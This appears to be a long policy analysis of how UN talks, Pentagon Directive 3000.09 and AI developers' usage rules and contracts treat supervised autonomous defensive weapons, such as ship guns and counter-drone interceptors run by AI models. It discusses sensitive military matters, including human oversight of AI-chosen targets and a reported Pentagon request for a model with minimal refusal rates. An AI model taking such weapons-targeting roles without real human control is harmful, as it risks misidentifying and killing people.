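This standard suits missile defence because it counts the captain's order as an exercise of judgment and does not require human review once a missile is in sight, when there is no time for it. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum level of human judgment. An order allowing automatic fire in one sector for twenty minutes may be appropriate, but so may one covering every direction for a month, and outsiders have no agreed way to show that a commander has gone too far.

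### The wording of the UN talks

ThePrint reports that states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols already restrict mines and blinding lasers. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so a single state can block them.

On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted elements of a possible instrument, including a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The description, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers combinations of weapons and other components that, "operating together", can find, choose and lethally attack a target without a human operator intervening.

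The description makes no exception for defensive systems. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that a system's intended purpose and main function do not affect whether the description covers it. The group had considered proposals to take purpose or function into account but had not adopted them, according to a United Nations transcript.

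Firing at a missile rather than a person does not exclude a gun from the description of a lethal autonomous weapon system either. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, explained that a lethal system still fits the description when its users only "damage or destroy objects". The chair read the final version the same way, treating a system as lethal if it could kill, and a Phalanx could because it can fire at aircraft and boats.

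The description excludes systems whose users have picked the specific target or group of targets. The chair's example of a group was a particular formation that the personnel had identified. If the users set only a category and the system finds the members, it still counts as autonomous. This boundary is very close to the Pentagon's, and the captain's gun is autonomous under both.

The gun is not unlawful just because it is covered. The expert group called for "control and human judgment" over such systems and agreed on measures to achieve it, without banning them all. Belgium's delegate recalled that even the earlier phrase, "human judgment and control", was a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control". Turkey said it understood the text to permit functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is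 the clearest reference to defence in the meeting's record, but it is only Turkey's reading of the text.

The December draft listed the kinds of limits that the captain set: types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It also called for a defined perimeter and for use only against military objects. In September the chair proposed deleting the limit on the number of engagements. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway's delegate said that limiting how many engagements the system could carry out before someone had to reauthorise it was a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

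Modern defences combine sensors, software and launchers in networks, and the combination can change from one shot to the next. EJIL: Talk! also points out that the words "operating together", read literally, could therefore extend the description to parts that are merely able to contribute to choosing a target. An AI model that sorted radar contacts for several ships might then count as part of an autonomous weapon even though it never gives an order to fire.

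The treaty's Review Conference had to decide in November what to do with these elements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, though one that understated the progress made. At a preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

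The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the agreement among its 128 member states as minimal. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which supports a treaty and sharply criticises both countries. A majority had at first backed a binding protocol by 2028. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were dropped. The instrument's legal force is still undecided, so a navy that sets its guns to fire automatically must follow the existing law of war and its own government's policy.

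### Objections to control in advance

The most practical objection is that conditions change after the captain gives the order. A flight of friendly jets may turn back early, or an airliner may leave its route. Norway's delegate argued that a decision made before activation is only sometimes enough, because the law requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean reassessing as circumstances change. Ireland had proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system".

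Singapore's delegate replied that in air defence, when threats arrive within seconds, a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully, so the Irish wording would be impossible to put into practice. In an earlier session, recorded in a separate UN transcript, Singapore had pointed out that commanders can set limits but cannot determine the weather or what an enemy does. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgment to the system whenever the law requires one.

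In the ship example, the two sides are describing different periods. Once a missile is within gun range, nobody has time to reassess anything. But the order that puts the gun in automatic mode may be in force for nineteen minutes before then, and if the crew hears by radio during that time that jets are returning, they have a good reason to switch the gun back to manual. A rule could require that the captain be able to cancel the order between engagements, without requiring review during one. The ship would need a reliable link to whoever controls the aircraft. USS Gettysburg's crew did not get an accurate picture from their link, and believed the friendly jets had all landed.

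A second worry is that advance control becomes a formality. Pakistan's delegate objected to a draft under which people exercise control "provided they determine" that the use will be lawful. A state could satisfy this by making the determination in good faith, regardless of what the system could do afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. Israel took nearly the opposite position. It wanted measures taken before use to count, and did not accept that the law requires a human determination for every use.

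Shorter orders are a partial remedy, but they require more approvals. An eight-hour night takes 24 approvals if each order lasts twenty minutes, and 240 if each lasts two. Nobody makes 240 careful decisions about the same gun in one night, and a captain with other duties would soon hand the job to a junior officer who approves by habit. It helps if orders expire automatically, because a distracted crew then can't prolong automatic fire by doing nothing, but the ship also loses its automatic protection if the crew forgets to renew.

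The third objection is that responsibility is diluted when many people each set one limit. An engineer chooses the speed threshold, a navy approves the software, a captain picks the sector and a sailor holds the stop button. If the gun shoots down a friendly jet, each of them can say that somebody else's decision mattered more. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintains that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Sri Lanka's delegate argued that war crimes depend on a person's intent and knowledge, which are hard to prove against a commander when an algorithm fails.

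Having a person approve each shot does not solve this problem. Soldiers approved the launch against the Tornado, and both investigations still found that they had followed the rules. Advance limits can make responsibility clearer if records show who set each limit and why. The British delegate defended advance measures as the way armed forces carry out a legal judgment.

Remote changes to the software would undo much of that clarity. Under the December draft, a system could not significantly change its own mission limits, including by learning during use, without human intervention. Belgium's delegate pointed out that "a human" might be an employee of the manufacturer who approves a change the system proposes, and asked for the words "a human operating the system". Israel preferred to allow updates within predefined constraints without real-time human involvement. If the software were updated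 halfway through the captain's twenty minutes, the gun might no longer match its description in the order.

### Mines and homing weapons

People were setting advance limits on weapons long before AI. A 1907 treaty bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them, and bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. The 1996 landmine rules require at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. At the talks, China's delegate mentioned weapons, dating back to the First World War, that the target itself sets off, so the operator cannot know beforehand when they will engage. Homing torpedoes and missiles also select targets from whatever their seekers detect, and crews control them through the launch direction, the moment the seeker switches on and the limited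 fuel.

In these precedents, governments accepted advance limits as a form of control, but they have not always found them sufficient. Mines killed civilians long after wars had ended, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban mines that a person sets off, even those with timers. The treaty still allows mines designed for vehicles and mines that a soldier detonates by command. It thus treats people and vehicles differently as targets, much like the ICRC's proposal. The ban has weakened lately, with Finland, Poland and the Baltic states leaving the treaty.

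The homing missile differs from the mine mostly in how much time can pass between the human decision and the attack. During a missile's thirty-second flight, a jet travels 7.5 kilometres, so a crew that has checked the surrounding airspace knows nearly everything that could get in the way. During the twenty minutes that the captain leaves the gun on automatic, the jet travels 300 kilometres. Checking that much airspace is demanding but possible for a ship in touch with its air controllers. If the captain left the gun on automatic for a four-hour watch, the jet would travel 3,600 kilometres, and the order would be more like laying a mine.

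## How US policy exempts supervised defensive weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The main exemption is for supervised defensive weapons, and it depends on what the weapon shoots at, what it protects and what kind of attack it responds to. Weapons that qualify are exempt only from this senior review. The Pentagon can still build a weapon that does not qualify if the officials approve it.

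### What the senior review checks

The Department of Defense issued the current public text in January 2023. It names three officials who give the first approval: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs both approvals.

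At the first stage, the officials verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. They also check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. At the second stage, they review results, including those from tests against realistic enemy countermeasures. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

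An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Replacing the software that classifies targets with a large AI model could well be such a change.

Exempt weapons do not need the three signatures, but the other rules still apply. The Department of Defense requires rigorous testing, a legal review and operator training for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Staff must also document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the Pentagon created a working group to support the senior officials' reviews. The group can also advise an armed service on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service asks.

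The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 policy excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although the separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Department of Defense has had to notify Congress of any waiver since the 2026 defence act.

### The exemption of 2012

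The original directive let human-supervised weapons "select and engage targets, with the exception of selecting humans as targets", but only for local defence. They could be used to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks on manned installations or on the manned platform carrying the weapon. A 2017 amendment updated titles and references but did not change the exemption.

"Human-supervised" means that a gun without a stop button needs senior review, though having the button does not guarantee time to use it.

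The exemption does not cover weapons that select people as targets, so a gun that picks out soldiers storming a base does not qualify, even if the defenders have very little time to respond. A weapon that fires at crewed aircraft can still qualify, because it selects the aircraft and not the pilot.

"Local" excludes a weapon that roams enemy territory looking for launchers, but the glossary gives no distance. "Intercept" and "attempted" limit the weapon to attacks already under way, which rules out a pre-emptive strike on a missile crew preparing to fire. Those two words impose much of the restriction that people expect from "defensive".

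The exemption covers "time-critical or saturation" attacks because a person cannot review each shot during them. The directive sets no threshold for the number of seconds or threats. A lone drone that radar detects nine minutes away does not seem time-critical, while 24 drones arriving together clearly could saturate a defence. A drone that leaves 100 seconds to respond might or might not count as time-critical.

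Officials apply the test before anyone has built the weapon, based on how the Pentagon intends to use it. A gun designed against swarms therefore keeps its exemption even when it faces a single slow drone. Regional commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exempt purposes, so leaving the gun on automatic against that drone might break the rule. But the rule sets no threshold for what counts as time-critical, so a commander who says the drone qualifies is hard to contradict.

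Under the last qualifier, an exempt weapon in 2012 had to defend either a fixed installation with people in it or the crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle that carried it. This requirement linked automatic fire to saving lives. It also limited where the weapon could go, because a gun that protects its own crewed ship cannot enter hostile waters without the crew.

### What the 2023 text widened

The 2023 directive replaced the exception for human targets with a requirement that targets be "materiel", a term it leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms to define, though the practical effect looks much the same. The directive also changed the definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, described a weapon that acts without further intervention by a "human operator", and the 2023 version has only "operator". Since the glossary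 defines an operator as a person, the change did not allow one machine to supervise another.

The larger changes concern what the weapon may defend and where it may defend it from. The table applies the two versions to six imagined supervised weapons. The first three fire only in response to time-critical or saturation attacks.

| Weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on a crewed ship, firing at missiles aimed at that ship | Exempt | Exempt |
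| Missiles on a destroyer, protecting a nearby carrier | Review | Exempt |
| Interceptor launcher 20 km from the base it protects | Unclear | Exempt |
| Gun on a deployed uncrewed boat, firing at boats that threaten it | Review | Exempt |
| Gun at a base, firing at soldiers who storm it | Review | Review |
| Drone searching enemy territory for radars | Review | Review |

The second and third rows reflect the addition of "networked defense". On a strict reading, the 2012 exemption for "onboard defense" covered a destroyer defending itself but not one defending the carrier beside it, although protecting the carrier is one of a destroyer's main jobs. The newer text covers both. It also covers a weapon located away from the base it protects, which suits defences that link distant radars and launchers.

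But a weapon with a longer range can hit more things by mistake. A gun with a range of 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, while a launcher with a range of 30 kilometres covers about 2,800. If air traffic were evenly spread, the launcher would have 100 times as many aircraft within reach at any moment. The clause still contains the word "local", but it is harder to say what that word excludes once the weapon may stand somewhere else.

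The fourth row comes from a new paragraph that exempts supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend "operationally deployed" remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The paragraph does not contain the words "local", "intercept", "time-critical" or "saturation", so a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could qualify even if its operator had ten minutes to review each target.

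Protecting such vehicles automatically can be justified, since they may operate far from help and are useless if an enemy can sink them cheaply. But the strongest reason for the original exemption was that people would die if the weapon waited. If nobody is aboard the boat, an operator who waits too long loses only equipment, while a gun that mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker may kill its whole crew. The requirement that targets be materiel might not exclude such a gun from the exemption, because a fishing boat is an object.

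Supervision is also weakest on uncrewed platforms. A sailor on a crewed ship can walk to a console, but the operator of an uncrewed boat needs a radio link, which an enemy may jam. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not begin choosing their own targets if they lost communications. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence. It does require weapons to stop or seek further instructions when they cannot keep to the commander's intended time and area, but this helps only if those limits are tight.

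Horowitz, whose office wrote the revision, described it as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense. Scharre told the same outlet that the old directive had required a review without explaining how to get one, and that the new version explained the process. Those descriptions fit the changes to the review process, but the paragraph on unmanned vehicles does widen the exemption. That change matters more as the Pentagon buys more of these vehicles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

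### No ban and no "human in the loop"

"The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. Under either version of the directive, officials could approve even a gun that fires at soldiers if it passed their review and complied with the law of war. The 2012 phrase about not selecting humans only limits which weapons are exempt from that review.

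The directive also does not require a person to approve each target. Its policy clauses and definitions never use the word "loop", as in "human in the loop". The Congressional Research Service explains that people can exercise the required "appropriate levels of human judgment" by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. Exempting weapons that select targets while an operator watches would make no sense if the directive required a person to approve every shot.

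Officials have nevertheless described the policy as if it did. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news article, an unnamed Defense Department official says the directive's position is that the military has always kept a human operator "in the loop" when it uses autonomous functions. The statement is defensible if the official meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, but it is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", which is that a person selects each target.

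A legislator or an AI developer who is assured that a human is "always in the loop" may conclude that the Pentagon has already ruled out the weapons they fear. Just Security concludes only that a natural reading of the directive authorises no offensive fully autonomous weapons at present, and adds that the department has never directly said it does not deploy them. The directive cannot settle the matter because it describes how weapons can be approved, not what officials have decided. The 2025 defence act requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

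### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. Three months after the 3 September deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 exemption is the latest one the public can examine.

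An unpublished update to the policy is possible. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and to explain it, but does not require it to tell the public. The memorandum also orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

The memorandum does not mention defensive weapons, so it gives no direct instruction to keep, widen or narrow the exemption. It asks for an update consistent with its general policy of faster AI adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers", which could justify a wider exemption. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, where controllable means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervised gun can meet that definition even if no one approves its shots.

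Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed of the revision. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent a hurried revision from harming Americans and allies. His six questions, listed by Senator Gallego's office (2026), included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. The exemption is weak on this point because it limits the weapon to materiel targets but does not require it to recognise friendly ones. Preventing friendly fire therefore depends on general rules on testing and avoiding unintended engagements.

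Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS he trusted the military to put reliability first. Just Security also saw no need for an overhaul but wanted clearer definitions. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected. A similar doubt could arise in missile defence if an operator approved firing on a group of eight drones, which then split up among airliners.

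Just Security also raises concerns about AI that plans or coordinates an attack without being part of any single weapon. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A model that ranked threats for a whole fleet might therefore fall outside its rules, or might be covered as a component of every launcher it served. An AI developer's model is more likely to be used in this role than to operate a gun.

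### The Senate committee's provisions

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put more of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defence bill that the committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement and specify what a system needs in order to allow human judgment. Operators would have to be able to supervise the system, intervene and return to manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its only categorical ban in this area concerned the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

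Those records would be valuable after an incident like the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, when none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository included cases where sailors held fire, which are largely missing from the public record of the Red Sea fighting, the Pentagon could estimate how often supervision prevents an error.

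The House bill requires the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but leaves more to its discretion. Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* on 15 October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate text was still the committee's. The Senate provisions do not appear to have become law by early December, so for now the Pentagon can change the exemption on its own authority.

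The committee's draft also called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and that idea has moved faster. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon is still seeking legislation for the command, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if none comes. The command could therefore start fielding large numbers of unmanned vehicles before Congress has decided what rules should apply to the weapons that defend them.

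### The counter-drone guidance

Hegseth also issued guidance to speed up defences against drones over American bases. The original memorandum, dated 28 September and released on 2 October, dealt with administrative delay, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). It called for quicker permission to use radio frequencies, shared data for weapon safety reviews, and software approvals in days or weeks instead of months.

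A corrected version of the guidance followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) says that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The correction mostly changed which lawyers handle the paperwork, with completed legal reviews now going to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser.

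Neither account reports a change to Directive 3000.09 or to who approves individual shots. The guidance makes it easier for a base to obtain a counter-drone weapon and permission to use it. The existing rules of engagement still determine whether a soldier must approve each target.

It could still have an indirect effect. Officials create a recorded risk if they delay a weapon to ask whether it can tell a drone from a medical helicopter, but not if they approve it immediately. Some pressure to approve weapons quickly is reasonable, since people can also die at an undefended base. But a fair record would also include the risk of acting too soon, especially in the US, where civilian aircraft may fly close to a base every day.

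### How well the policy would serve as a private red line

AI developers that want to permit missile defence could learn a lot from the directive. It classifies weapons by who selects the target, so the same test applies to a simple gun and a sophisticated AI. Its main exemption combines several conditions, none of which would be enough alone. Two of these are that the weapon is used for local defence and that it targets materiel rather than people. The first excludes a drone that hunts trucks across a border, and the second excludes a sentry gun that shoots people.

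The directive also treats failure to defend as a harm. Its glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, not "never engaging targets". A red line based only on wrongful shots would not account for the 28 soldiers who died in Dhahran when Patriot did not fire. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or targets can trigger a new review, so approval for one use does not automatically extend to the next.

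The 2012 exemption is the better starting point for a developer that wants a narrow exception, because it requires people to be in danger and an attack to be under way. The developer would need to add the 2023 language on networks, because the 2012 text alone would exclude a destroyer that protects a carrier. The paragraph on unmanned vehicles is much harder to justify in a developer's own rule, because it drops most of the conditions that made the exemption defensible.

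The Pentagon can exempt a weapon from senior review because it still controls the tests, the crews and the orders. It can fly its own aircraft past a new radar, dismiss an operator who fails a drill, and forbid automatic mode in a busy corridor. A supplier that copied the exemption's wording would have none of these powers, and secrecy may prevent it from learning how the weapon performed.

To be about 95% confident that a system misreads fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000, testers need roughly 30,000 independent trials without an error. A system that misread one flight in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). Coalition aircraft flew that many sorties over Iraq in about three weeks in 2003. An AI developer does not operate military aircraft that could supply these trials, and it may have to repeat much of the testing when it releases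 a new model.

The directive also relies on commanders, who are accountable for how weapons are used. Its exemption depends on a weapon's intended use, and a commander who goes beyond that use disobeys an order. A company can cancel a contract, but it usually cannot see when a gun approved for defending a base starts firing at trucks on the road outside. NSPM-11 would restrict suppliers further. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, which would conflict with any developer's plan to enforce its red line with a remote switch. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to limited waivers.

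Defenders of the Pentagon's position can reply that this is how it should be, because voters and Congress can hold the government to account for its weapons, while an AI company answers mainly to its owners. This argument is strongest when the government follows its own rules, and some evidence suggests it does not always do so. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons that recognise targets. Officials acknowledged that the projects did not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, though the Senate committee wanted to put that office in charge of checking autonomous weapons.

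A developer also has no control over future versions of the directive. If its contract refers to the directive without fixing the version, the 2023 exemption may change after the next yearly review. If the developer instead copies the 2023 wording into its own policy, the wording stays the same, but the developer has to take over from the Pentagon's lawyers and commanders in deciding what "local" and "time-critical" mean in that policy. It usually has to do so without seeing the radar data, the test results or the orders.

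## What AI developers' red lines permit and forbid

AI developers' rules on weapons are much shorter than the Pentagon's, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google include no exemption for local defence. The companies also word their rules differently, so one may forbid a weapon that another would allow.

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case, in which a launcher at an airbase fires small interceptor drones at attack drones. A general-purpose AI model receives the radar tracks, chooses targets and orders each launch. The base commander has restricted it to firing at uncrewed aircraft within 10 kilometres, for twenty minutes after an alarm. A soldier watches the screen and can stop the system. Under Directive 3000.09 this is an autonomous weapon system, and it is exempt from senior review if the Pentagon intends it to defend against saturation attacks.

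### Anthropic

Anthropic's rules for ordinary users of Claude are stricter than those it offered the Pentagon. Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "develop or operate software or components" for the working functions of weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It has no exception for defence, uncrewed targets or human supervision, so customers may not use Claude to run the interceptor or write its code. Another clause forbids tracking people "or their property" without their consent and gives battlefield management as an example. Read literally, that covers tracking an enemy's drone on radar. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026 and lists new provisions on weapons among the changes.

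The policy also lets Anthropic agree on different limits with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. For the Pentagon, the contract therefore matters more than the public policy, and Anthropic insisted on a narrower limit there. In his February 2026 statement, Dario Amodei objected only to *fully* autonomous weapons. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical, but that frontier models were "not reliable enough" to power them. According to Fortune (2026), he added that without proper oversight such systems could not be trusted to show the judgment that professional troops show every day.

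Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that remove people from the loop entirely, so his red line probably doesn't forbid the interceptor, which a soldier can stop. An Anthropic spokesman also said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses", according to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. But Amodei's reason for the red line still applies to the interceptor, because an unreliable model can pick the wrong aircraft even when a soldier is watching, and the soldier may well not notice.

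He did not say what error rate would make a model reliable enough. Without a published threshold, no one, including the Pentagon, can show that a model has met Anthropic's condition. He was also describing the models of February 2026, and his judgment may not apply to later ones.

The Pentagon has moved most of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Emil Michael estimated that about 90% had moved by September, including all work on Maven, the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

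### OpenAI

OpenAI's red line forbids using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". On a plain reading, this rules out the interceptor, because the interceptor is an autonomous weapon and the model directs it.

The contract clause is weaker. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI quotes a promise that it will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore depends on Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not a person's approval of each shot. The contract seems to permit the interceptor under either reading of "human control". If it means approval of each shot, the policy doesn't require it for the interceptor and the clause doesn't apply. If it means supervision, the soldier provides it. The Pentagon could also argue that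 the system isn't directing the weapon "independently".

OpenAI amended the agreement on 2 March 2026, but the changes only tightened the terms on domestic surveillance. OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change in Pentagon policy could not loosen it. But in the published wording, the date of the directive appears only in a sentence about testing. The clause on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a government lawyer could read that as whatever policy is in force at a given time. This could matter soon because the White House has ordered a rewrite of the directive.

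In July OpenAI published a longer set of principles, explaining that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Instead, people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and the constraints on use. The destroyer captain and the airbase commander set nearly the same limits. OpenAI adds that judgment must be "meaningful in practice", so giving a soldier a stop button but no time to press it would do little to meet the requirement.

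The July principles need no defensive exception, because OpenAI rejects a categorical line between offence and defence. It points out that the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose and context. But the reasoning that permits the interceptor could also permit a drone that hunts trucks in a marked-out valley for twenty minutes. OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" for targeting and says its decisions will build up precedents, like case law. It has promised to share those precedents within the company but has not promised to publish them.

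OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the contract restrictions consistent with the new principles and supports legislation on autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gave the ban in its original wording on 26 November. The two texts are consistent if "direct autonomous weapons systems" means directing them without appropriate human judgment, which would make the ban much narrower than most readers would infer from the original wording.

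### Google and xAI

Google once had a broader rule. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which analysed drone video for the Pentagon, the company promised not to build weapons or anything whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Even then, Google could have argued that the pledge didn't cover the interceptor, since its purpose is to destroy uncrewed machines. The company dropped the pledge in 2025.

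Google's classified contract of April 2026 has softer language. As quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it states that the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control". The interceptor's model does select targets, but a veto and a set of limits may be enough to count as "appropriate" oversight. According to The Decoder, Amos Toh of New York University's Brennan Center thinks the phrase does not necessarily require a person to act between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The outlet also reports the view that "should not" only marks a use as unwelcome, so the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract.

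Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who said the company is committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against autonomous weaponry without appropriate oversight. Google has been firmer in choosing its projects. The Next Web reports that the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources.

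xAI, which makes the Grok models, does not appear to have published any comparable red line. Its parent SpaceX is among the firms whose tools the Pentagon will put to "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. On those terms the interceptor is acceptable if it is legal and the Pentagon approves it. The evidence is indirect, because xAI's classified contract is not public. Michael wanted every developer on "the same exact terms", as Fortune (2026) quotes him, but at least OpenAI and Google ended up with different ones.

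### What the companies signed

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing the government. The pages cover prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, and some later amendments. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon to refine their models for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

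Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the last phrase casts doubt on the red lines, because the companies had signed up to build autonomous systems long before they announced limits. The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck or a drone that maps a minefield, and the government blacked out the descriptions of the later deliverables. The contracts show that the companies agreed to help with military autonomy in general, which none of their red lines forbids.

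OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 contains a section called "System Oversight" that is redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments, where such a section would most likely appear.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document with a disputed clause that calls for "minimal refusal rates" from the model. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says that it was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. None of the released documents is marked as a draft, so the only evidence of the document's status is what the two parties say. Even if OpenAI did reject the wording, the Pentagon wanted a model that would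 seldom refuse an order.

The contracts also commission the companies to forecast the risks of their own models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, considers this a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessments. Her objection applies to a red line based on reliability, because a developer that may sell a model for weapons once it meets that standard has a financial reason to judge it reliable enough.

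### Where a model could sit in an air defence

In the interceptor, the model does the two most sensitive jobs, choosing targets and ordering launches. A model could also have a smaller role, such as writing the launcher's software months before any attack, combining reports from several sensors into tracks, or ranking threats for a soldier who approves each shot.

OpenAI's first public step into air defence was fairly modest. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on protecting troops from drones. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) reports that OpenAI's models would join Lattice, Anduril's software for linking sensors and weapons, to help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately". Anduril said in a statement quoted by Military Times (2024) that the models would be trained on its library of data on drone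 threats, pull together urgent information and reduce the burden on operators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the work as a way to protect American troops.

The partnership came fourteen months before OpenAI announced its red line, and the two are compatible as long as a person decides what to shoot. Two years on, neither company appears to have announced a fielded system or published test results. The partnership is good evidence that OpenAI considered defence an acceptable purpose, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI's models perform well in that role.

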